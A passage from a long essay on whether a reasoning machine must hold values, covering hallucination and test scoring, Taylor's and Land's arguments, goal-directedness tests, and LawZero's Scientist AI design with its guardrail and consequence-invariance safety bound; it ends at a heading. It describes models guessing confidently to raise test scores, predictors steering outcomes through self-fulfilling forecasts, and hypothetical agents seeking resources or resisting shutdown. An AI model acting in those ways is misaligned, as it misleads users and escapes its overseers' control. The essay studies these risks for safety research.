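Language models mostly answer in sentences, which rarely include probabilities. A model that doesn't know somebody's birthday could reply that there is a 1 in 365 chance it is 7 March, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this would sound unnatural. In practice the model either states a date or says that it doesn't know. It therefore needs a confidence threshold for answering, which depends partly on how people grade its responses.

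Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a model without wants will learn to guess if it is tuned to score well on such tests, because a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They think this helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently.

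Now suppose that a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × L, compared with zero for abstaining. So the model does best to answer when:

p > L / (1 + L)

If L is the penalty for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is L/(L + 1), which is the threshold from Rudner's problem with C1 = L and C2 = 1. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 9 gives 0.9, and a penalty of 99 gives 0.99. The usual tests have a penalty of 0, which treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. That is a judgment about the stakes, even if the test writers never thought about it.

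No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Making up the capacity of a lift does more harm than making up the meaning of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest stating the penalty in the question, even if the figure is somewhat arbitrary. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they tested this on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more when the penalty was higher, so a user can state the stakes in the question. But the models still answered far too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by not answering at all.

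The trainer can also set the stakes. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), researchers rewarded models for saying "I don't know" and found that the size of the reward directly controlled the balance between answering correctly and making things up. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers with little loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. After such training, the tendency to guess or hold back belongs to the model, but like the Thinker's taste for citable ideas, it is weak evidence that the model has a preference about the world.

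Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, tests factual knowledge. Among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, it measures the share that the model got wrong instead of abstaining or answering in part. This rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, 68%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong, or roughly 70% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

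Carbon had the highest net score, 54, which works out to about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 wins 68 to 59 if there is no penalty for wrong answers, and Carbon wins 54 to 46 if each one loses a point. They would tie at a penalty of a little over half a point.

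## When does a rule of reasoning count as a value?

The machines described so far follow rankings that came from designers, users or training. The argument's fourth premise, that to rank is to value, implies that a machine that follows such a ranking has a value, wherever the ranking came from. One of the few people to have defended anything like this premise in detail is the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who argued in 2019 that every factual claim relies on at least one "ought".

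### Checking a proof

Take a mathematician who believes a theorem because she has checked the proof. Her checking is worth something only if she read the symbols correctly, remembered the early lines when she got to the later ones, and applied "for all" to every case. She could easily do any of these badly, so she has to try to do them well. In outline, Taylor's argument goes like this:

1. A reflective reasoner has some account of why its beliefs are likely to be true.
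2. That account relies on things doing their jobs, such as eyes that report what is on the desk.
3. To rely on something to do a job is to treat it as a tool, and to hold that it ought to do that job.
4. Some of the jobs, like checking the proof, are the reasoner's own.
5. So the reasoner must accept that it ought to do them, or give up the belief.

In Taylor's sense of "ought", an agent believes that it ought to do something if it has an internal tendency to make itself do it. She compares this to a set point, like the temperature a thermostat is set to. She doesn't mean a moral duty that binds everybody.

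She supports the first step with a piece of probability. Let X be some claim and R the event that the reasoner's own system reports X. Suppose the reasoner thinks that the system would report X whether or not X was true, so that p(R | X) and p(R | not X) are both 1. Then p(R) is 1 too, and Bayes's rule gives:

p(X | R) = p(R | X) × p(X) / p(R) = p(X)

The report makes no difference, so a reasoner who started at 0.5 can't consistently become certain of X because of it. Critics replied that this affects only reasoners who have an opinion about R. Cats find their way around furniture, presumably without any view on whether their eyes are reliable, and most people seldom think about it either. Taylor's argument is about reasoners who do have an opinion about R.

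Another critic brought up a theorem prover for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The program applies fixed rules to the axioms and prints results such as "1 + 1 = 2", apparently without any oughts. Taylor answered that the prover isn't reflective, because it can't explain where its axioms came from. Taylor also argued that its output counts as a claim only under an interpretation. Somebody has to regard the program as having the job of proving theorems before it makes sense to call it right, or to call it broken when a hardware fault makes it print "1 + 1 = 3". A mathematician who trusts the output also relies on many oughts, such as that she ought to make sure the software implements the axioms.

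If a system must have oughts to count as making claims, then claims require oughts by definition, as one critic told Taylor. She replied that some such condition is reasonable, because a smart agent that could never be persuaded that 1 + 1 = 2 wouldn't really be making claims about whole numbers. That's fair, but it doesn't help with the prover, whose proofs are just as valid whether or not printing them counts as making claims. Someone who wants a machine to produce and test conjectures needs output that people can interpret and rely on, and on Taylor's own account, the oughts behind that output can belong to the people.

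If the machine is reflective and keeps a record of how often its own reports turn out to be true, it might have oughts in Taylor's sense, but they would be epistemic standards. Taylor says that such standards leave an agent free in much of what it does. The one closest to an outcome preference is "preserve memories", which she lists among the things a reasoner needs to hold on to the meaning of a theorem. A machine could do that by storing two copies of each line of the proof and repairing any that changed. A machine with the goal of keeping its memory intact permanently might resist being switched off, but checking a proof doesn't require that goal.

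Taylor also thinks that some of the oughts are ethical. If a mathematician decides to publish a false theorem, her decision is evidence that people who reason like her have done the same, so she has reason to doubt what she learned from journals. A critic pointed out that false theorems are unusually easy to catch. Fear of undermining the journals should therefore be a weaker reason for honesty in mathematics than in other fields, yet mathematics seems to have less fraud.

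### Any goal, or no goal

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The thesis is about whether intelligence requires a particular goal, which is a different question from whether it requires any goal at all.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates its thesis with aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. The same planning would serve an unpaid agent that simply wanted paperclips, so the weak form of the thesis holds that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that the agent needn't be twisted or complicated, and that designing its thinking is no harder than the problem of making paperclips.

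Even if an intelligent system could have almost any goal, it doesn't follow that it could have none. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a version of the orthogonality thesis and defines an AI as an algorithm that can achieve goals in varied situations. He adds in a footnote that "we need to assume it has goals, of course". A machine that only answers questions may not meet this definition, and if it doesn't, his conclusions don't apply to it.

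One of Arbital's supporting arguments is more relevant. The philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality slip from statements about what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Arbital's argument relies only on a modest version of this point, that people can find out whether it is sunny without considering whether they should go outside. Even a paperclip maximiser's planning can be broken into factual questions, such as how many paperclips a given plan would produce. A machine could presumably answer those questions without wanting paperclips.

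Someone or something would still have to choose the questions. Arbital points out that a paperclip maximiser doesn't need curiosity to do science, because it will study electromagnetism whenever that helps it make paperclips. Its goal determines which questions it studies. A machine without such a goal would need another source of questions, and the obvious one is a user.

Some philosophers have defined intelligence so that an agent with unreasonable aims doesn't count as intelligent. The reply on Arbital is that an agent able to surround a star with solar collectors is just as powerful whether or not we call it intelligent. The same reply works against Sutton's definition, which requires an intelligent system to have a goal.

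### Beliefs and values that don't separate

In 2024 Taylor returned to the subject and argued against the strong form of orthogonality. Under her "obliqueness thesis", becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values, though not so much that all agents end up with the same ones. She doubts the usual division of minds into beliefs that improve as an agent gets smarter and values that stay the same.

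Her neatest argument is that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. The standard rational agent chooses the action a with the highest total:

Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

The sum runs over the possible worlds w, P(w) is the probability of each world, and U(a, w) is the utility of doing a in that world. The agent's choices depend on P and U only through their product. Doubling P in some worlds, halving U in those same worlds, and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 therefore leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

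Suppose one doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a tumour and considers missing it 18 times as bad as operating needlessly. If we count a needless operation as 1 unit of harm, she expects 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 units from not operating and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from operating. A second doctor puts the chance at 2/3 and considers the two mistakes equally bad, so he expects 2/3 and 1/3. Both doctors therefore judge not operating to be twice as bad as operating. They will keep agreeing on whether to operate as test results come in, provided they agree on how strongly each result counts for or against a tumour. Someone who saw only their decisions couldn't tell which doctor thought a tumour was more likely and which was more concerned about missing one.

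The doctors' priors are hard to distinguish from values only if we see just their decisions, so the example does not show that any prior might be a value, which would have supported premise 4. If the doctors also state their probabilities, the difference is obvious, and records of a few hundred similar patients will show whether the true rate is nearer 10% or 67%. Beliefs and values are therefore easiest to tell apart in a system that reports probabilities and leaves the decisions to others. They remain hard to separate where no evidence bears on the prior, as with a mathematical statement that nobody can prove or refute.

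Taylor also argues that perfectly consistent preferences take more computing than any limited agent has, so an agent's preferences tend to become more consistent as it gets smarter. Goals are expressed in concepts, which change as the agent learns. People evolved attachments to food and friends long before anyone knew physics, and even "make paperclips" becomes awkward to express for an agent that thinks in terms of quantum fields. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate a goal from an old picture of the world into a new one.

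All of this concerns agents that already have values. It doesn't show that a machine without values must acquire them, though it does give designers a reason to worry. Taylor says that simple attempts to build beliefs and values as separate parts tend to produce "optimization daemons". A system meant only to predict might search through an enormous number of programs and find one with its own aims, which then takes over. Her examples are mostly thought experiments about idealised systems with vast computing power, like Solomonoff's. They support the weaker claim from the first section, that a conjecturing system without preferences is hard to build.

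### Does thinking have its own drive?

The British philosopher Nick Land goes much further than Taylor. He starts from a list by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro of things that an agent with almost any goal has reason to seek, including its own survival, efficiency and resources. Most writers regard these as means. *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a blog post that disputes Land's view, quotes his claim that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land argues that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating a means. He gives most importance to the drive to become more intelligent, which he calls the will to think.

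If Land is right, any sufficiently intelligent system would want to survive and acquire resources. These are outcome preferences, so this would be a serious problem for LawZero's plan.

To make his case, Land adapts a well-known thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. Arbital uses the original to argue that agents protect their goals. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. To refuse it, Gandhi would have to trust something more than he trusts intelligence. Land thinks nobody can argue for that without undermining their own position, because anyone who thinks about whether to take the pill is already relying on thinking to decide.

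In one thought experiment, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him smarter but might change his values. If he reasons about whether to take it, he has accepted reasoning as a way to settle that question. He needn't want as much intelligence as possible whatever the consequences, just as I can use a map to decide where to go without wanting a bigger map. One critic also noted that, besides taking or refusing the pill, he could look for a safer way to become smarter, or first try to work out what it would mean to preserve his values. And a machine that starts when a user types a question hasn't decided to think.

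Land's point about nature isn't decisive either. *Of Machines and Monkeys* grants that human values may all have begun as ways of spreading genes. But it argues that if the universe has no purpose, people are free to choose their own, and they can choose to love their neighbour as freely as to maximise intelligence.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay in Land's tradition, gives a more careful version of the argument. It concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but denies that one is likely to prevail. It argues that among agents that improve themselves and compete, those whose goals lead them to become more intelligent have an advantage over those that must keep a fixed idea of paperclips intact while everything else they believe changes. The essay lists results that would count against this, such as agents with rigid, narrow targets routinely winning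 in complex environments. A commenter offered ants as a counterexample, since they are enormously successful without being clever. The reply was that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and would lose if they were.

So the essay's argument depends a lot on what does the selecting. Pocket calculators have spread with no drive to do so, because people found them useful and made more. A theorem prover lasts as long as mathematicians keep running it. If people ever let machines copy themselves and compete for computing power, the argument would apply, and it would be a good reason not to let them, but it doesn't show that a system that thinks must have a drive to spread.

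### Must a general intelligence choose its own problems?

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion from Popper's philosophy. He thinks that all new knowledge comes from creative guesses and creative criticism, and that any person or machine able to produce explanations must work this way.

Deutsch contrasts such a thinker with a chess engine. A chess game has far too many possible continuations to search them all. He says every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more closely to branches likely to end in checkmate. That works because the goal never changes. A general intelligence could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or to invent a new game. Deutsch says the search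 for understanding has no predetermined objective, because objectives are "ideas like any others" that the searcher invents and improves along the way. He concludes that programmers who want a general intelligence will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

Deutsch still holds this view. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". It also reports that he accepted a test proposed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Under this test, a future model would count as a general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it.

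Deutsch is clearly right that objectives change during research, as they did for the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve. But the mathematicians made the changes, and AlphaEvolve still improved on known results. Deutsch could answer that a better construction isn't an explanation. That may be so, but then his argument covers only part of science, and he would need to show that a machine can't produce explanations for questions that somebody else has chosen. Graduate students often produce explanations for questions their supervisors have chosen.

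Deutsch relies on Popper's view that there is no criterion of truth, but that view doesn't supply the missing step in his argument, because a machine can eliminate theories that fail their tests without having objectives of its own.

Part of the disagreement is about what to build. Deutsch wants a general intelligence to be a person with a person's rights, and he thinks that creating one that couldn't help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child to lack the capacity to choose a path in life. By his standards, a machine that takes its questions from users and wants nothing isn't a general intelligence, and LawZero might accept that.

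### Three tests for having a value

Taylor, Land and Deutsch all describe thinkers that have values, but to find out whether a particular machine has one, somebody needs a test.

Fornasiere and colleagues judge whether a system has a goal by whether it breaks a symmetry. Before anyone builds a chess engine, nothing favours White over Black or winning over losing. The engine has a goal because it favours one result over the other, all else being equal. They add that something counts as a goal only if a plausible alternative, such as its opposite, could have been chosen instead. The chess engine meets this condition because reversing the sign of its scoring would make it try just as skilfully to lose.

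The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a looser test. He asked whether treating something as having beliefs and desires helps to predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns this into a measure. A decision is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we could predict it by assuming the system was maximising that function.

Suppose a chess position typically allows 30 legal moves, and someone who assumes the engine wants to win can assign a probability of 1/2 to the move it makes. Someone who assumes it plays at random would assign that move 1/30. Each move is then 15 times as probable under the first assumption, and after ten moves the factor is 15^10, or more than 500 billion. Assuming that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees also predicts its behavior very well, but it adds nothing to the description "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees",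 which predicts just as well.

Orseau and others based a 2018 method on that comparison between a goal and a plain mechanism. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), the method uses Bayesian reasoning to calculate the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" rather than a "device". Orseau's group tried it only in small grid worlds.

The third test is whether the system's behaviour maximises some utility function. Everything passes this test, even a stone lying in a field, because any behaviour maximises a function that assigns 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else. Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will act as if it were maximising expected utility, but those theorems assume that the agent has preferences, so they can't show that a system has any.

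Here is how the three tests come out for six cases:

| Case | Prefers one outcome in the world to another? | Do goals help to predict it? | Maximises some utility function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, 20 degrees to 15 | Hardly, a simple rule does as well | Yes |
| Theorem prover | No | A little, as looking for proofs | Yes |
| Classifier trained on log likelihood | No | A little, as trying to be right | Yes |
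| Chess engine | Yes, winning to losing | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking agent | Yes, futures where it learns more | Yes | Yes |
| Natural selection | Doubtful | Often | Yes |

The thermostat is a minor problem for the symmetry test because it passes, yet few people would say that it values warmth. Fornasiere and colleagues can accept this result because they treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and call something an agent only if it also has intelligence and a range of possible actions. A thermostat has almost none of either. Armstrong's informal test, that an agent has goals if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, would also count the thermostat as having goals.

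The theorem prover and the classifier matter most for premise 4. Both favour some outputs over others without breaking a symmetry, even though a designer could also reverse the classifier's training score and get a program trained to give wrong answers. The classifier's standard favours "tumour" for patients with tumours and "no tumour" for the rest, so it is neutral about how many patients have them. The chess engine's standard, by contrast, favours one state of the board whatever the board is like now. A machine can rank thousands of hypotheses by an epistemic standard like the classifier's without passing either of the first two tests in a way that would be a problem for LawZero.

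Natural selection ranks variants by how many descendants they leave, although nobody is doing the ranking. Biologists can often predict an animal's features by asking what would have helped its ancestors to reproduce, as if selection had a goal. But a planner whose goal was to produce descendants would be very unlikely to create a species that invented contraception. If natural selection has no values, then premise 4 is false as it stands, because selection ranks without valuing. Anyone who says that selection does have values is using the third test, and should say that the stone has values too.

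The knowledge-seeking agent has no preference about which theory is true, but it passes all three tests because it will act to get more evidence. By contrast, if two theories fitted all past observations equally well, the system that Fornasiere and colleagues describe would average over both, with no drive to run the experiment that could decide between them.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching a system's behaviour or by looking inside it. A measurement shows only how well some formal model fits. This hardly matters for a thermostat, because everyone agrees about what it will do next, and whether to say it has a goal is a choice of words. It matters more for a powerful AI, because a preference that makes no difference in any situation the testers try could still make a difference later,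 and a classifier that tests for goals can give a different verdict in different surroundings. A model that labels old scans can't affect whether those patients have tumours, but a forecaster rewarded for self-fulfilling predictions could learn to prefer a predictable world. That is why LawZero puts its main effort into the training process. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) begins its case for safety with consequence invariance, the condition that training must never reward a model for what its outputs bring about.

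## A design without preferences: the Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. Its main project, the Scientist AI, is the most developed attempt to build a machine that forms and judges hypotheses without preferring any outcome. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compares it to the laws of physics, which have no preference for one state of the world over another. He also calls it a theoretical scientist rather than an experimental one, because it tries to explain data it didn't collect.

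In February 2025, shortly before LawZero was founded, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warned in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that AI companies were building agents with goals that nobody had fully chosen. Models that imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and models that learn from reward may acquire the drives that Omohundro listed. As an alternative, the researchers proposed the Scientist AI, which combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. They wanted it to help human scientists, check the actions of other AI systems and assist with research on building smarter AI safely.

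They argued this without equations. Bengio's team published the mathematics in the summer of 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which also divides the system into more parts.

### One sentence through the system

Suppose that a drug company's website contains the sentence "Our new drug prevents malaria." (The example and its figures are invented.) An ordinary language model that trains on this page becomes slightly more likely to write the same thing. LawZero would rewrite the sentence before training starts:

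*The company stated on its website on 3 May 2026: "Our new drug prevents malaria."*

This record is true whether or not the drug works. LawZero calls the rewriting contextualization and would apply it to most text, recording that somebody said something. Only direct measurements, the output of executed code, and proven statements would normally enter the dataset as plain facts.

The central part of the system is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement y and some context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Training pushes Q towards the Bayesian posterior:

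P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

P_0 is the prior and D_n is the dataset of n records. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so the Predictor only approximates it.

Let the prior probability that the drug prevents malaria be 0.1. The company would very probably advertise a drug that works, say with a probability of 0.9, but it might well advertise one that doesn't, say with a probability of 0.6. Bayes's rule then gives:

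p(drug works | company's claim) = 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.14

The claim has hardly changed the probability that the drug works. A thousand websites that copied it would add very little, because they would probably have copied it whether or not the drug works. But a trial result that is 16 times as probable if the drug works as if it doesn't would raise the probability to 0.73. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. A system trained on contextualized records of these claims would learn more about the people who make them, but wouldn't necessarily come to agree with them.

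If most records only report who said what, the Predictor needs some other way to learn about drugs and planets. One job of the Explainer, a second trained model, is to help with this by proposing statements that might explain a record. For the company's claim, it might propose "the company is short of money" or "the drug stops the parasite from entering blood cells". It must always include the claim itself, "the drug prevents malaria", as a possible reason the company made it. The Predictor then gives each proposal a probability, and training corrects those probabilities according to how well they fit together and explain the records. A user who later asks about the drug should get an estimate of whether it works, rather than what the company would say.

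The Explainer also helps when the system answers questions. Suppose the Predictor gives the statement about blood cells a probability of 0.2. It gives the drug a 0.6 chance of preventing malaria if that statement is true, and a 0.03 chance if it is false. The combined probability is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.144, which is close to the direct answer of 0.14. If the two answers were far apart, the training score would penalise the inconsistency. In practice, the system would average over several sets of proposals.

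This arrangement splits Popper's method between two models, with the Explainer conjecturing and the Predictor criticising. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call them the generator and the estimator, argue that only the Predictor has to be neutral. The Explainer may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, as long as the Predictor can judge them fairly. The Predictor can discount a bad argument, but it is less able to correct for one the Explainer never produced. The yeast robot Adam drew a mistaken conclusion because its model contained no kinase controls, and the Predictor could similarly be overconfident if the Explainer never proposed the right rival hypothesis.

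The last part is the scaffold, ordinary program code that puts questions to the Predictor and decides what to release. It includes a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to compare the risk of some harm H if the system releases an answer with the risk if it doesn't:

added risk = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. If the added risk, measured in log-odds, reaches a threshold, α, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of a number. For example, setting α to the logarithm of 2 blocks any answer that would at least double the odds of harm.

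LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it. If the chance of harm without an answer was 1%, releasing the figure would have multiplied the odds of harm by about 42. The scaffold would presumably release the malaria estimate of 0.14.

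### What training may not reward

Consequence invariance rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on the effects of answers. It also means the developers can't release several versions of the Predictor saved during training and keep the one whose forecasts turn out best, or score a version by the effects they expect it to have. They can still train the Predictor to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. If they later observe what an answer led to, they can add that to the dataset as an ordinary record for a new training run.

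LawZero uses an example to show the danger of rewarding self-fulfilling forecasts. A footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup wants to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

Bengio's team gives a mathematical version of this in which a number moves up or down one step each turn. The chance that it moves up equals the probability the Predictor publishes, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor could publish 3/4 whenever the number is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above 10, which would drive the number towards 10 while every forecast remained accurate.

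Accuracy tests can't detect this steering, so the team's formal definition uses symmetry. It considers swaps between possible futures that share the same past and were equally probable under the prior. In the example, one such swap exchanges left and right, which turns a Predictor that steers towards 10 into one that steers towards −10. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats these two Predictors alike. The ideal posterior meets the stricter condition of not changing at all under such swaps, so it can't steer towards either number.

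But a Predictor that steers towards 0 is its own mirror image, so this symmetry doesn't exclude it. The team acknowledges this gap and says that the protection depends on how many symmetries the system's language can express, which the team hasn't analysed. The formal rule is therefore weaker than the informal one. It protects best against steering towards outcomes that have many equally probable counterparts, and real disasters may not have many. The team also says that the rule would be hard to verify by watching what a system does.

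### The safety bound

The central theorem sets a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor at any step:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Here, a Predictor is "dangerous" if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answered.

The other terms depend on sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal posterior. Each band contains some dangerous Predictors and many harmless ones. R_shell is the largest dangerous share in any band when the network's starting values are random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C_bad were instead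 a trillion, the limit would be 1, which is true of any probability.

The dangerous share can't exceed C_bad × R_shell in any band, so it can't exceed that product overall, however training distributes Predictors among the bands. The main question is whether the two factors are small.

The team expects R_shell to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users would require it to approve 100 harmful replies to each. That makes 10,000 mistakes, all in the dangerous direction. If one Predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000.

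The team offers this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure could be badly misleading, because one false thing a network has learned can cause many mistakes. If a network had wrongly learned that cutting people off from their friends does them no harm, it might approve all 10,000 replies, and the share would be closer to one in 100. The team admits in an appendix that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the errors that matter are ones a network can easily make with little change in its loss.

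Bengio uses the game of Go to explain why agents are rare. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 moves, a random player has a 10^−200 chance of choosing every move correctly. Yet developers routinely train programs that win at Go, because the training rewards winning. The rarity of dangerous networks among random ones therefore offers little reassurance if training favours them.

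Consequence invariance removes the most obvious pull toward dangerous Predictors, but training could still favor them by accident. It responds to properties such as the size of a network's errors, which might happen to correlate with danger. The team gives reasons to expect such coincidences to be limited, but it doesn't estimate C_bad and says that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be calculated in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

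The inequality itself needs only a finite C_bad, along with a technical condition on where training can end up. The wider case for safety rests on further assumptions:

- Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss.
- Training obeys consequence invariance.
- The prior and the dataset are neutral, and nobody has chosen them to steer what happens later.
- The ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail. This isn't automatic, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could add up to an unacceptable one.
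- The harm requires many coordinated errors, or very large ones, rather than an isolated honest mistake.
- Withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false in an emergency ward.

The theorem also defines danger by the ideal posterior, not by the true state of the world. Even a perfect Predictor may fail to block a poisonous chemical if nothing in the dataset suggests that it is poisonous. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse either.

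A simpler result doesn't require C_bad to be small. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and the system is then safe if the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. But this result applies only after the Predictor has converged. Any real training run will stop before then, and the result doesn't rule out a dangerous Predictor at that stage.

### The values that remain

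Fornasiere and colleagues don't want human scientists to be disinterested. They describe human science as "rightly situated, shaped by the questions and interests that impact human life". They want a disinterested machine because they aren't yet sure that AI can handle the responsibility that comes with such interests. The interests then have to come from people, and the design has several places for them:

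| Choice | Kind of value | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| A prior that favours short descriptions | Epistemic standard | Designers |
| Which records to collect | Research priority | Designers, and whoever produced the records |
| What to record as plain fact | Epistemic standard, stakes judgment | Designers |
| How much training to spend on questions about harm | Research priority, stakes judgment | Designers |
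| When the use of a tool counts as a success | Epistemic standard | Designers |
| What counts as harm | Outcome preference | Designers, on society's behalf |
| The guardrail's thresholds | Stakes judgment | Designers |
| Which questions to ask | Research priority | Users |

The prior is unusually important here because the definition of consequence invariance depends on it. The swaps may exchange only futures that the prior makes equally probable. No prior is fully neutral, and if the prior makes one future more probable from the start, the definition allows training to favour that future too. In most cases the result would be a mistaken belief rather than a desire, but the team recognises that somebody could deliberately design a prior or a dataset so that even an honest posterior led to harm.

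Contextualization brings back Rudner's problem of when to accept a hypothesis. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its examples of factual statements, but the team would record an ordinary claim in a scientific paper as something its authors said. Somebody therefore has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to count a claim as fact. By default, the design treats a doubtful claim as something somebody said. This is sensible, since a false "fact" could distort many other probabilities, but it depends on the judgment that a false fact does more harm than a missing one.

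The designers also decide what the Predictor should be good at. Its loss is an average over many questions, and the team requires that questions about harm get a minimum share of the weight. As a result, a network with limited capacity will probably be more accurate about harm and perhaps less accurate about something else. That priority is reasonable for a guardrail, but it doesn't follow from the goal of accuracy alone.

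The rule for tools is closer to a purely epistemic standard. The system may search a database or run a simulation only if this brings its answer to the current question closer to the posterior. If a trained component chooses the tools, its developers should judge it only by whether accuracy improves. This seems safe for a database search, but a component with unrestricted tools might learn that extra computing power improves nearly every answer, which would give it the same reason to acquire resources as Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. To prevent this, the team relies on scaffold code that people can inspect, and it leaves the design of a full tool-using agent for later.

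Even the guardrail's unit of measurement involves a judgment. In log-odds, a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts the same as a rise from 10% to 18%. The designers also set a floor to avoid infinite values, and with a floor of one in 1,000, the first rise would not count at all.

The guardrail favours futures without H over futures with it, and the team describes it as intentionally sensitive to consequences. The complete system therefore contains a preference about outcomes, in code that people wrote and can read, and the claim to have no preferences applies only to the Predictor. Bengio thinks society should decide what counts as harm, preferably through democracy. His team concedes that a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole AI alignment problem. They think a rougher definition is enough here, because it affects only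 the guardrail and the analysis of the system, and nothing in training rewards the Predictor for getting around it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose savers read the system's forecast of whether their bank will fail. If the forecast is below 30%, they keep their money in the bank, which then has a 5% chance of failing. If it is 30% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be correct, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the system gives.

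Researchers call this performative prediction. The team deals with it by treating a published forecast as an action whose effects the Predictor can estimate like those of any other action. The scaffold asks how probable y would be if the system published q, and looks for a forecast that agrees with its own effect:

q = Q(y | the system publishes q as its forecast of y)

The Predictor only answers this for each q, and the scaffold chooses among them. Training never uses the effects of a published forecast to correct the Predictor.

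LawZero's researchers have suggested several ways to handle such cases. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed making predictions for an imaginary world in which the AI doesn't exist or doesn't affect anything. That removes the incentive to steer, but the forecast may be wrong once people read it. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the least committal forecast about the future. If that means the one closer to even odds, the scaffold would publish 90% and ruin the bank. The 2026 paper also allows the scaffold to prefer the safer forecast, which here is 5%. This is clearly the best of the three for the savers, and it works because the choice depends on a preference about outcomes.

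Sometimes no forecast would stay accurate once it was published. If drivers stay at home whenever the system predicts a traffic jam, and all set out whenever it doesn't, every definite forecast will be wrong. The scaffold can then publish the forecast with the smallest error.

All of this depends on accurately predicting what would happen if q were published, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. The records cover only what happened after the forecast that the bank's customers read, not what would have happened after a different one. The team suggests creating small artificial cases in which forecasts affect results and adding them to the dataset.

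### Goals inside the network

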